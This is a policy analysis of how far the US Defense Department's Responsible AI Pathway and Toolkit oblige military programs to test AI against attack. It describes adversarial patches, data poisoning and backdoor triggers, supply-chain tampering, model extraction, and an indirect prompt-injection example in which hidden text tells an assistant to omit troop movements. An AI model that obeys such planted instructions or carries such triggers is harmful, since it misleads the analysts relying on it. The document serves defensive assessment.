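# Robustness against attack in the US Defense Department's Responsible AI Pathway and Toolkit

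## What an attack on a military AI system is, and what makes Pentagon guidance binding

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), signed in June 2022, is a plan for applying the US Department of Defense's ethical principles on artificial intelligence (AI) in its daily work. The Responsible AI Toolkit (the Toolkit) is a set of questions, worksheets and software tools that help project teams follow that plan. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) first released it in November 2023. Both cover much besides security, which here means the risk that an enemy will deceive, corrupt or copy an AI system. How far they oblige a military program to prepare for such attacks depends partly on the type of attack, since some are much harder to test for than others, and partly on the documents' legal status, since the Pentagon publishes a lot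 of advice that nobody has to follow.

### The attacks

The study of these attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out its vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. They separate predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI, which produces text and images. Within each, they sort attacks by the stage at which the attacker intervenes and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. An attacker may aim to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing, or extract information from it. With generative systems, an attacker may also aim to bypass limits on misuse. The taxonomy excludes break-ins to the computers that run the AI, because ordinary cybersecurity already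 covers them.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and changes what it receives. Take a drone whose detector marks vehicles in the camera image. The enemy prints a patterned sheet and lays it on the roof of a truck. A person looking at the image still sees a truck, but the detector marks nothing. To find such a pattern, an attacker solves an optimisation problem. In its early form, for an image x, a model f and a wrong label t, the task was to find the smallest change δ that produces the wrong label:

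minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t

An attacker who has the model can compute how each pixel shifts the output and adjust the pixels accordingly. A patch on a truck can be large and visible, but it has to work at different distances, angles and light levels. Vassilev and colleagues cite printed glasses frames that fooled face recognition and black and white stickers that fooled a road-sign classifier. Object detectors are harder to fool because the attacker must defeat the classification in many boxes at different scales. Researchers designed an attack called ShapeShifter to do this.

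Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the answers typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker who cannot query the model can build a proxy for it. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a briefing from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes a test of this on face recognition. The evaluators trained two networks of different design on separate parts of one collection of faces. They treated one as the deployed system and the other as the enemy's proxy, altered images to fool the proxy, and fed them to the deployed system. The deployed system's performance fell substantially across 100,000 image pairs.

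Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker inserts or alters some of the data. One of Bastian's military examples is a tool that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alert at anything unusual. An intruder can plant variations in the traffic the tool learns from, then later hide the real intrusion among them. A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training examples, then later shows the finished model the same pattern to activate the backdoor. Without the trigger the model can perform normally, so an ordinary accuracy test may well miss the tampering.

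The attacker may also tamper with a model before the program receives it. Suppose a contractor adapts a pre-trained image model from an outside supplier to satellite pictures of harbours. If someone at the supplier has built in a trigger, the adapted model may miss any ship with a certain deck marking, even if the contractor's own data are clean. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a supply-chain attack and expect exposure to it to grow as more organisations build on models made by others.

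Prompt injection is an attack on language models. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read later. For example, an intelligence analyst might ask an assistant to summarise fifty foreign news pages, one of which contains an order, in white text on a white background, to leave out any mention of troop movements. The model receives both the analyst's request and the planted order as text, and may follow the order. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect injection under loss of availability, corrupted answers and leaked information. The damage can be greater if the model has access to private files or can take actions itself.

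Model theft, which the taxonomy calls model extraction, is an attempt to recover a model's design or its learned parameters. Bastian gives the example of an enemy who captures a hardened device with analytic software inside. Even if the enemy cannot open the software, they can feed it inputs, record the outputs and train a copy. They can then practice evasion attacks on the copy, so losing one drone can make every other drone that runs the same detector easier to evade.

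### Fog and an opponent

Engineers use the word robustness for two properties that call for different tests. One is natural robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change: fog, a new kind of terrain, a dirty lens. The other is adversarial robustness, the ability to keep working when somebody is trying to make the system fail. If L measures the model's error on an image x with true label y, the expected error under natural conditions is an average over the conditions D that the system will meet:

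E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ L(f(x), y) ]

Against an attacker, each term in that average becomes a worst case over the set S of changes within the attacker's reach, for instance every pattern that fits on a one-metre sheet:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Suppose a detector finds 95 out of 100 trucks in fog. Testing it on more foggy pictures will sharpen that estimate, and a commander can plan around the five misses because nobody chooses the fog to defeat the detector. The commander can't rely on the same figure against an opponent, who will look for a pattern that hides a truck from the detector and then print it for all 100 trucks.

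Opponents also adapt to defences. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner got past ten published methods for detecting altered inputs, and how Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen defences by designing a new attack for each. They conclude that testers should use adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, rather than rely only on a library of known ones. Bastian's briefing describes an assessment of software that scans public text for propaganda, in which checks such as spelling correction reduced attacks by 74 percent and training on altered examples reduced them by 83 percent. These figures need caution because the briefing reports no second round in which the attacker knew about the defences.

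Some defences resist attack better. Adversarial training, in which developers add attack examples with their correct labels to the training data, makes a model more resistant but usually somewhat less accurate on clean data. Randomized smoothing, which takes the model's most likely answer under added random noise, gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness, though only for some inputs and for changes of limited size. Widely used models have no general proof of security of the kind that cryptographers can sometimes offer. A passed test is therefore evidence about the attacks that the testers tried, and the strength of that evidence depends on their knowledge and effort.

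Attackers don't always use advanced mathematics. In one study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Bastian allows that some military systems have little to fear from attacks of this kind. But he says in the same briefing that such attacks are well within the means of a well-resourced adversary, and that developers who think about resilience at all mostly think about expected input. A project team that does so could report in good faith that its system is robust because it had tested the system in bad weather, even if it had not tested it against attack.

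### Which documents bind a program

The department currently goes by two names. President Trump made "Department of War" a secondary title by executive order on 5 September 2025, but only Congress can change the official name (USAFacts, *Department of Defense or Department of War*). The House passed a bill with the new name on 22 July 2026, by 216 votes to 212 (Freking, 2026, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*). A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft dated 15 November still provides money for the "Department of Defense", which remains the legal name. Many of the department's recent papers use "DoW".

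One of those papers, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), sets the rules for the rest. This instruction, in force since 20 January 2026, defines the formal documents, or issuances, that make policy across the department. The table shows the main types, which rank below statute and above advice.

| Document | Who approves it | Does it bind a program manager? | Who can make exceptions? |
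|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President | Yes, where it covers the program | Only those whom the statute empowers |
| Directive | Secretary or Deputy Secretary, apart from some charters | Yes, usually through the senior officials it tasks | Officials it names, or the Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| Instruction | A Principal Staff Assistant | Yes, where it covers the program | Officials it names, or higher authority |
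| Manual | A Principal Staff Assistant, a principal deputy or certain other Senate-confirmed officials | Yes, on procedure | Officials it names, or higher authority |
| Signed strategy | Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Only if one of its tasks reaches programs | The signatory or a successor |
| Guidebook | The office that writes it | No, unless an order, issuance or contract requires its use | No exception needed |
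| Voluntary tool | The office that writes it | No, unless an order, issuance or contract requires its use | No exception needed |

A Principal Staff Assistant is a senior official, such as an Under Secretary, to whom the Secretary has delegated a field of policy. The types of issuance differ in content as well as rank. A directive contains no procedures and, unless it is a charter, cannot exceed twelve pages. It assigns responsibilities to the heads of large organisations, who must then delegate the work. An instruction may add general procedures, and a manual gives detailed steps, so a program manager is more likely to find a concrete task in these lower-ranking documents.

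The department has two shortcuts for making policy. In urgent cases, a directive-type memorandum can take the place of a directive, instruction or manual, and it lapses after two years unless the department extends it. A Secretarial policy memorandum, signed by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, can make policy outside the issuance process. A strategy is not a type of issuance. Its force comes from its signer's authority over the offices it names, and it can only indirectly affect programs it does not mention.

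Guidebooks and tools are not binding. The Department of War instruction treats an issuance as authoritative only if it appears on the department's official issuances website, so an office cannot create a binding rule by posting a guide on its own pages. Only a Principal Staff Assistant may approve an instruction, and the January 2026 list of those officials does not include the head of the CDAO. The office would therefore need the signature of someone on that list to turn the Toolkit's questions into an instruction. A program manager can still choose to make the questions binding on a contractor by writing them into the contract.

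Whether a program can be excused from a requirement depends on the issuance that imposes it. The issuances instruction has no section on such exceptions; the waivers it assigns to its administrators concern the format and processing of documents. The directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, allows the Deputy Secretary to waive its senior-level review in cases of urgent military need. A manager needs no waiver to skip a voluntary worksheet.

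### From the principles to the Toolkit

The Pathway and the Toolkit are both based on five ethical principles that the department adopted on 21 February 2020, which call for its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "reliable" principle is the most directly relevant to attack. It calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses", whose "safety, security, and effectiveness" will "be subject to testing and assurance within those defined uses" throughout its life. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles on 26 May 2021 in a memo titled *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021). She also ordered a working council under the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to write the Pathway within 150 days, by late October. Hicks signed the finished Pathway, a list of tasks for offices,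 in June 2022. The CDAO, which had absorbed the center, released the Toolkit, with questions for individual projects, in November 2023 and a version for generative AI in December 2024.

The wording of the "reliable" principle leaves it unclear whether attack testing is required. The principle lists security alongside safety and effectiveness as something to test, which suggests that it is. But it calls for testing "within those defined uses", and attackers look for inputs the designers never considered. A strict reader could say that the defined use is finding trucks, so the system must be tested on a truck with a printed patch on it, which is still a truck. That test would fall outside the principle if a more lenient reader defined the use as finding undisguised trucks.

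### Four questions

How much any of these documents demands depends on who must act, what they must do, who checks, and what follows from failure. Suppose a rule requires the program behind the truck detector to test it against printed patches. That establishes who must act and what they must do. But if the program manager can satisfy the rule by writing that the team ran the test, the rule relies on self-attestation, which is a program's own statement that it has done something, unchecked by anyone outside the program. A program here means the government office together with its contractors, so a contractor's test of its own detector still counts as self-attestation, however skilled the testers. It would no longer be self-attestation if an independent test office repeated the attack or at least examined the records.

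The fourth question is separate from the third. An outside office may find that a patch defeats the detector but have no power to delay the detector's use, so the program has faced a real check with no fixed consequence. Another program may be subject to a rule that denies approval to untested systems but requires no proof of testing beyond the program's own statement.

The "reliable" principle answers only the second question, and only in general terms, by requiring that the security of AI undergo testing and assurance. It does not specify a tester, a reviewer or a penalty. In the 2021 memo, the Department of Defense applied the principles to all its AI "of any scale" and told the center's director to assess and report on progress across the department. That assessment covers the department's overall progress, so it could be favorable even if no one had tested a particular detector with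 a printed patch.

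## The 2022 Pathway: tasks for offices, not for programs

The Pathway assigns Pentagon offices tasks for putting the five ethical principles into practice. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022), a press report on the signing, describes a 47-page document with six parts, called tenets: governance, warfighter trust, product and acquisition, requirements validation, the responsible AI ecosystem, and workforce. Each tenet has a goal, estimated timelines and numbered tasks called lines of effort, 64 in all. According to the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the CDAO's responsible-AI division coordinates these tasks, while responsible-AI leads and teams own them across the department's components, which are large organisations such as the Army or a defence agency. The manager of an Army truck detector works several levels below the Army's lead and owns none of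 the tasks.

Within a year, the leads also had to send the CDAO "exemplary" uses of AI, best practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk, FCW reported. They could have included a printed patch that defeats a detector as a failure mode. But they relied on programs for this information, and a program that had never attacked its own detector would have had no such failure to report.

### How the Pathway describes the threat

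The Pathway's glossary entry for "Robust AI" covers both natural changes, such as different lighting, and adversarial attack. The advantage of this broad definition is that any call for robust AI in the Pathway includes resistance to attack. But a team that has tested its detector only in different lighting can cite half of the definition to call it robust, and a superior who reads only that word in the team's report can't tell whether the detector was tested against attack.

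The strategy text is more specific about poisoning. It warns that adversaries could enter the training and update cycles of AI systems through the supply chain. The mention of updates is important because an update can add a flaw that was absent when the system was first tested. Suppose the contractor behind the truck detector delivers a new version every month, trained on fresh images from a labelling firm. The January version is sound and passes its tests. Someone at the firm then adds a few hundred pictures of trucks with a painted stripe and labels them as empty road, and the March version misses any truck with the stripe. If the program tested only in January, nobody finds out until an enemy paints the stripe on its trucks. To guard against this, a program has to test each update and keep track of who handled the data.

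The CDAO's own testers raised similar concerns in August 2022, weeks after the signing. Their slides, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), gave several reasons to keep testing systems in service. Software changes continually and may keep learning, performance falls as real data drift away from the training data, and adversaries adapt to a system's weaknesses. The slides described this testing as a new part of the office's work and left its central problems open, including how to instrument a fielded system for monitoring. The Pathway therefore warned about update cycles before the department had settled how to act on that warning.

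### The tasks that bear on attack

Seven lines of effort, or parts of them, address attacks on AI systems directly or could easily cover them. Five belong to the tenet on warfighter trust, which treats testing as a way to give soldiers good reason to rely on AI.

Line 2.1.1 calls for a test framework, a general account of what testers should examine and when. Line 2.1.4 calls for test plan templates and requirements, which would affect a program's daily work more directly. If a template had a compulsory section on attack, every team using it would have to write something there, even if only a reason for not testing. Some other document would determine whether teams had to use the template.

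Part (d) of line 2.1.2 concerns tools to detect attacks. It may be technically the hardest of the seven, because researchers had already defeated many published detectors. A detection tool also has to work while the system is in use, when no label shows the right answer. A hidden truck in the field produces the same output as an empty road, whereas an evaluator in testing knows that the truck is in the picture and can count a miss.

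Part (c) of line 2.1.6 covers research, and line 2.1.7 covers guidance on AI security. The department lists the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which is appended to the Toolkit, as the product for line 2.1.7.

Line 3.1.1, under the tenet on products and acquisition, asks for an acquisition toolkit, a set of materials for officials who buy AI. Part (b) covers testable criteria, and part (c) covers contract clauses that provide for independent government testing. Such clauses are the Pathway's most promising way to turn advice into obligation, because a contract binds a vendor even if the document its clauses came from does not. If a vendor delivers the truck detector as a sealed product, government testers may be able to attack it only through queries. A contract that gives them the model itself lets them run much stronger attacks.

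A clause of this kind gives the government a right to test, though a program may choose not to use it. The clause would still allow the government to check the result itself. Without it, the program may have only the vendor's own test report.

Finally, line 4.2 calls for testable requirements. A military requirement states what a system must be able to do, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, approves those that concern several services. If a requirement for the truck detector said only that it shall be robust, testers would have to decide what "robust" means, and the program could dispute their choice. Testers could pass or fail the detector if the requirement were instead that it shall find at least 80 of 100 trucks when each carries a printed sheet of up to one square metre, made by a team that has a copy of the model. Line 4.2 encourages this second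 kind of requirement but lets requirement writers decide whether to mention attackers.

### Develop, create, explore, require

Most of the Pathway's tasks require an office to develop, create or explore something. An office finishes a task to develop or create a framework, template or tool once it exists, even if no program uses it. A task to explore an idea requires less, because the office can complete it by considering the idea and rejecting it. The CDAO could therefore complete every testing task on time even if no program had tested its detector against a printed patch.

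Lines 2.2.1 and 2.2.2 of the Pathway do use the verb "require" of vendors, so its drafters were able to make demands of industry when they wanted to. These tasks concern training, documentation and interfaces. They help an operator understand a system, and good documentation could help a bit against attack, for example by telling the operator which conditions the vendor tested. An interface that displays the model's confidence helps less, because attackers can often make a model confident in a wrong answer, and when a patch hides a truck, the screen may show no marked object and therefore no confidence score.

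Even these two tasks affect vendors only indirectly. The Pathway addresses the department's offices, and a vendor has no duty under it until an official writes the demand into a contract. The strongest verb in the tasks also applies to something other than attack.

One sentence outside the task list is stronger than the tasks. The Pathway states that an AI capability that is ready to deploy "must undergo processes" showing that it meets security standards, among others. This requirement is mandatory and applies to the system itself. If the standards cover adversarial attack, then the Pathway does require some kind of attack testing before deployment, and the weakness of the tasks matters much less.

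The sentence doesn't identify the standards, however. In June 2022 the most obvious candidates were the department's existing cybersecurity rules, which protect the computers and networks that an AI system runs on. A truck detector can satisfy such rules, with encrypted links and no unauthorised users, and still miss a truck with a patterned sheet on its roof. "Security standards" probably doesn't refer to AI security guidance or test requirements, because offices still had to write those under lines 2.1.7 and 2.1.4 of the Pathway.

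"Security standards" could also mean whatever standards are in force on the day of deployment, so the sentence would cover rules on adversarial attack once the department issued them. This more generous reading fits the wording, but it makes the sentence depend entirely on later rules that would bind programs anyway. On either reading, the sentence doesn't specify who runs the processes or what happens to a program that skips them.

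### The case against fixed requirements

The Pathway deliberately favours a flexible approach over "rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements", with good reason. The Department of Defense explains the Toolkit's design in similar terms, citing the variety of uses, risks and priorities across the department and the speed at which the field changes. The department's AI includes logistics forecasts and office software as well as target recognition. A rule that made every team hire people to attack its system would waste money on a tool that predicts demand for spare tyres from the Army's own records, though someone might want to corrupt even that data.

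Experience from testing partly supports the drafters' choice not to set a fixed threshold. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a CDAO briefing from February 2024, lists lessons from the office's work with programs, including that the metrics a team starts with will not be the right ones for its system and that AI makes it harder to determine how much testing is enough. If the Pathway had set a threshold in 2022, such as a maximum loss of accuracy under one named attack, programs might still be tuning their detectors to that attack while opponents used better attacks.

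These arguments are much stronger against prescribing a particular test than against requiring programs to consider attack at all. The department could have told each program to write down who might attack its system and how, test against the most plausible attack or explain in writing why not, and show the result to someone outside the program. The tyre forecast would need perhaps a page, while the truck detector would need a proper trial. Because such a rule names no technique, it could fit each use and still apply as techniques change. It would take time and need reviewers who understand the subject, and in the February 2024 briefing the CDAO listed the lack of maturity and domain knowledge among the department's AI testers first among its key problems. But a shortage of reviewers is a better argument for phasing in the requirement than for omitting it.

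### The test frameworks

The CDAO delivered the test framework as four documents, which it announced on 20 May 2024, almost two years after the Pathway (CDAO, 2024). The first covers the AI model and its data. The second covers systems integration, meaning the model's place in a larger system, including security. The third covers human systems integration, meaning how people work with the system, and the fourth covers operational testing, in which a system performs realistic missions.

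Testers can check for attacks at several of these levels. For the truck detector, a model tester could add digital patches to stored pictures and count how many trucks the detector then misses. An integration tester could check whether an intruder can alter the camera feed or swap the model file, and a human-factors specialist could check whether an operator notices that something is missing. In an operational test, a team playing the enemy could print the best patch and drive real trucks under the drone. In its briefing, the CDAO describes operational testing as testing "against realistic adversaries". If the enemy has the means to attack AI, those adversaries ought to include people who know how to make patches.

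The frameworks are advice to testers. According to the announcement, they are meant to "empower" test professionals and are a first step, to be followed by more detailed guidebooks and codebooks. In the February briefing, the office said it aimed to get testers without AI expertise to a solution that is 80 to 90 percent complete. That would be a large improvement for a test team that knows missiles but has never examined a neural network. But an opponent looks for whatever the testers left out, so the remaining 10 to 20 percent matters more when testing against attack than against weather.

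The same briefing also lists the goal of supporting testers by "implementing best practices as policy". Someone in the office evidently thought that advice alone would leave testers in a weak position when negotiating with program staff who want to move fast. Under the January 2026 issuance rules, the CDAO cannot issue such policy on its own signature. An undated CDAO web page still offers the frameworks as resources, alongside questions that teams can ask themselves, such as whether they have feedback loops for refining models. A team may learn a good deal by answering carefully, but nobody outside it sees the answers unless the team shares them.

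A different office has since taken up the CDAO's four frameworks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), a guidebook from the director responsible for developmental testing, has a section on them. Developmental testing takes place while a system is still being built, so the frameworks have reached the people who advise programs when a weakness is cheapest to fix. The guidebook may also partly fulfill line 2.1.4, the task on templates and requirements, but a guidebook cannot impose requirements. Binding test procedures have come through other channels, such as the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) on operational testing of AI.

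### JATIC and HEART

The tools came through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that develops and collects software for testing AI models. *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, one of the program's contractors, says JATIC was needed because military programs had been building their own test tools, with little assurance that one program's software would work with another's or was mature enough to trust. Kitware has an interest in saying so, but a survey quoted in the CDAO's briefing found the same pattern of local spending and found that programs consistently wanted department-wide support.

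At first, JATIC was "focused entirely on AI Model Testing", according to the briefing, and within that on computer vision, specifically image classification and object detection. The CDAO reasoned that tools for testing models can serve many missions, whereas later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular system and its use. This scope suits the truck detector, but it left out language models, and with them prompt injection, as well as the trial with real trucks and printed sheets. The office acknowledged part of this gap by listing the lack of tools for operationally realistic conditions among its key problems.

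The briefing's tool list separates two kinds of robustness that the Pathway's glossary covers with one term. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to mimic real sensors and conditions. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences, and Armory, from Two Six Technologies, is a testbed for running attacks at scale. The briefing marks the last two as existing open-source software, which fits JATIC's stated purpose of bringing existing work on AI testing into the department. A team can run both kinds of test and report the results separately.

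Other tools on the list may help against poisoning, though the CDAO did not present them that way. RealLabel, from MORSE Corp, compares a model's answers with the labels in a dataset and flags likely mistakes. If a model trained on clean pictures is given a picture of a striped truck labelled as empty road, its answer will probably differ from the label, and a person can then check the picture. But if the team has already trained the model on the poisoned pictures, its answer may match the attacker's label. RealLabel was built to catch honest errors, so it offers only limited protection against an attacker who knows how it works.

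IBM and the JATIC program also made a version of the toolbox for defence, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART). *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page on the two libraries, describes HEART's emphasis on military uses such as drones and surveillance. HEART is a curated subset of the larger toolbox, according to its documentation. It uses the same conventions for models and data as other JATIC tools, so a tester can run an attack and a natural robustness test on the same detector without rewriting the code for each. It also has guides, worked examples and an application for people who write little code.

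With these tools, a tester could first measure how many trucks the detector finds in ordinary labelled images. The tester then chooses an attack and limits what the attacker may change, such as the size of a patch. The software searches within that limit for alterations that make the detector fail, and the tester measures performance again on the altered images. If the detector finds 95 of 100 trucks before the attack and 30 after it, it has a serious weakness. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the detector may be resistant or the attack may be poorly suited to it. Vassilev and colleagues' advice on adaptive attacks therefore applies here too.

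Neither JATIC nor HEART fully covers the task on detecting attacks. HEART lets a program attack its own model before an enemy does. The tools in line 2.1.2(d) are supposed to reveal an enemy's attempted attack, which for a fielded system means watching live inputs and updates. The CDAO does link the two activities in its briefing, arguing that test software should be connected to the systems developers use to train and release models, so that tests run again whenever a model changes. This would help with the truck detector's monthly updates, but not with a patch that the enemy first displays on the battlefield.

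Programs and vendors could get testing tools, so access was not the main obstacle. In early 2024 the CDAO offered JATIC's current tools to anyone with a military or other government email address, or one from a federally funded or university-affiliated research centre. Commercial vendors normally lack such an address, but they can run the same attacks because IBM's toolbox and HEART are open source. Programs can also buy AI test technology and tools through the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, a standing contract open to any US government agency.

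A test that the truck program buys in this way still counts as self-attestation if only the program sees the report, because the manager can then file away a bad result. The CDAO's assessment team is a better candidate for a real check, since its staff work for another office and had supported tests for several programs by early 2024. But the briefing describes that work as a service to partners, which the office was "actively seeking", so a program that expected an embarrassing result could decline to take part.

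### The missing acquisition toolkit

The contract clauses have had less success. The CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a summary of the Toolkit, lists an acquisition toolkit "with standardized contract language" among the additions planned for "the near future". No public version appears to have followed. A contracting officer who wants independent government testing of a truck detector can still require it, but has to draft the clause alone, defend it to the vendor's lawyers and know enough about attacks to ask for access to the model. A standard clause would have made the demand routine and harder for a vendor to present as one buyer's odd request.

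The table sets the seven tasks beside what the public can see of their results.

| Line of effort | Subject | Public product |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Test framework | Four CDAO test frameworks |
| 2.1.2(d) | Tools to detect attacks | JATIC and HEART, in part |
| 2.1.4 | Test plan templates and requirements | Possibly the 2025 developmental test guidebook |
| 2.1.6(c) | Research | None clearly tied to the task |
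| 2.1.7 | AI security guidance | DAGR |
| 3.1.1(b) and (c) | Testable criteria and contract clauses | None; the CDAO lists the acquisition toolkit as planned |
| 4.2 | Testable requirements | None clearly tied to the task |

An office may have done work that it did not make public. Research on attacks against military systems may be classified, and a requirement that states how large an adversarial patch a detector can withstand would help an enemy. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of public standard contract language, since vendors have to read it before they sign.

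The products that did appear are mostly frameworks and software that help a willing program. Contract clauses and testable requirements could have put pressure on an unwilling one by giving government testers access to the model and a threshold to hold the program to, but there is little or no visible sign of them. The Pathway does not penalize a program in either case. Its estimated timelines apply to the offices that own the tasks, so if the CDAO is late with a contract clause, the truck detector can go ahead without one.

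## The 2023 SHIELD assessment: what it asks about attack

The CDAO wrote the Toolkit for people who build, buy or test a particular AI system. Its core is the SHIELD assessment, a list of questions that covers a project from first idea to retirement. A few of the questions concern attack. In its summary of the Toolkit, the CDAO credits several earlier sources, including a set of worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military.

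### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that DIU published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021, after 18 months of work with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, companies and other government offices. The guidelines come with three worksheets, one each for planning, development and deployment.

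The question closest to attack belongs to DIU's development phase. Contractors must explain how they will prevent data manipulation, according to *Ethics for an Automated Army*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. In a fuller version in the CDAO's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire*, an appendix to the Toolkit, teams must say whether they have a plan to prevent "the intentional or unintentional manipulation of data or model outputs" and who is responsible for it. The CDAO probably took this question from DIU, because the questionnaire also covers the other subjects of DIU's development phase, which are monitoring, audits and responsibility for system changes.

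The word "intentional" means that the question covers attacks. Manipulation of data includes poisoning, and a team could read manipulation of outputs to include a printed patch that hides a truck. But the question is about a plan, and a contractor could answer that only four employees can edit the training images, which is a sensible precaution against poisoning but would not help against the patch.

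Press accounts differ on whether DIU's guidelines were mandatory. IAPP's *Department of Defense issues responsible AI guidelines*, citing MIT Technology Review, says they were required for outside developers of military AI. FedScoop's *DOD organizations plot implementation of ethical AI in new guidance* specifies that they applied only to DIU's own acquisitions, a small fraction of what the military buys. Jared Dunnmon, DIU's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that DIU offered them "not as DoD policy" but as guidelines drawn from experience. He also told FedScoop that DIU could write them into statements of work and contract milestones.

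The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) did expect answers within its own projects. Eleven vendors piloted the guidelines in 2022, and DIU writes in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* that vendors, military partners and its own managers "must" address the questions in each phase. It classes the guidelines as program recommendations, not legal requirements, but a contract could still oblige a company to comply. Companies usually proved compliance with a completed worksheet that DIU had accepted. DIU didn't require vendors to solve the problems they reported. The process succeeded if the vendor found and documented issues, so a company could complete the worksheet by writing that a printed patch defeats its detector and that it has no remedy yet.

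In a number of cases, vendors' first responses were too short for DIU to judge whether the program complied. DIU was able to notice this because a program manager and a technical expert led each project, with support from a separate responsible-AI team. DIU was also the buyer, so its approval of a worksheet came from inside the program, but the separate team gave each project a reader with less stake in it. DIU estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, which is enough time for a vendor to describe an attack test but not to run a serious one. DIU added that, to its knowledge, nobody in the defence establishment had yet audited an AI system in use.

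### How the assessment works

The CDAO first issued the Toolkit as a document for department staff in September 2023, as MeriTalk reported, and opened an interactive version to the public on 14 November. SHIELD stands for six activities: set foundations, hone operationalizations (turn principles into something a team can measure), improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring. The questions follow the CDAO's seven project stages: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use. Item 5.1.3 is the third item under the first heading of the fifth stage, testing.

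Labels on each item show which roles it concerns, such as program manager or test specialist, and whether each role is responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed. Users can filter the list to see only their own items. The labels help settle who should act, but they are only suggestions. *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?*, the CDAO's guide to the Toolkit, allows for "teams of one", in which a single person covers several roles. On such a team, the person who built the truck detector also has to try to break it.

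Statements of concern connect the stages of the assessment. According to the CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation*, they can be as short as one or two sentences, and each includes an estimate of impact and likelihood. For the truck detector, one might read: "An enemy could hide vehicles with a printed sheet. The likelihood is moderate and the impact is high." The team then prioritizes the concern, proposes ways to reduce the risk and decides how to measure progress. At later stages the CDAO prompts the team to update the statement, so a statement about patches could keep the team considering them through years of staff changes.

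Teams draw up the statements from their own risk assessments. The prompts for those assessments mention cybersecurity and supply chains among a wide range of social, political and economic factors, but they don't mention crafted inputs. Teams can record a concern about adversarial patches, but a team that has never heard of them may not think of it at this stage unless the risk guide appended to the Toolkit suggests it.

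After finishing, the team can export its answers as a PDF or as JSON, a structured text file that it can reload later or send to a colleague. According to the CDAO's help page, the web application stores no answers, so the team's own copies are the only ones. If a team dislikes its answers and deletes them, neither the CDAO nor anyone else can tell that the assessment took place. On the tool's current home page, the CDAO recommends creating an account, which lets teams save projects and share a workspace. An account makes the record easier to keep but doesn't oblige a team to show it to anyone.

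### The questions about attack

The table lists the items in the first web version that deal with attack or would be natural places to raise it. The last column gives the least informative truthful answer a team could give.

| Item | Stage | What the CDAO asks | Shortest truthful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.5 | Intake | How the team will identify "compromise or misuse of the system" | "Users will report it" |
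| 2.5.2 | Ideation | Whether the team has processes for avoiding, identifying and mitigating compromise or misuse | "Yes" |
| 3.2.4 | Assessment | Whether irregularities in the data come from error or from "natural or adversarial perturbation" | "Sensor error" |
| 5.1.3 | Testing | Whether the team has tested for robustness against "Adversarial attack" and "data poisoning", among other things | "Yes" |
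| 5.1.5 | Testing | "If applicable, leverage red-teaming techniques or bounties" | "Not applicable" |
| 5.2.3 | Testing | "Have you conducted a security review/threat modelling and risk analysis?" | "Yes" |
| 6.1 | Integration and deployment | Whether the system works "in an operational context, on the operational hardware" | "Yes" |

Item 3.2.4 of the CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* is the first to mention an adversary. The team looks for oddities in its data and judges what caused them. This can catch clumsy poisoning, such as a few hundred striped trucks labelled as empty road, if somebody notices the stripes, but a careful attacker tries to leave no oddities. Two neighbouring items could help more. Item 3.2.3 covers who has access to the data, how the team protects it and what ensures its provenance. Item 3.2.5 covers data for later updates, which is how the poison reached the truck detector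 in the earlier example of monthly deliveries. But under 3.2.5 the team only has to check new data for the problems in 3.2.1 and 3.2.2, which concern how people collected and labelled it. The team doesn't have to apply the items on protection and adversarial perturbation to the new data.

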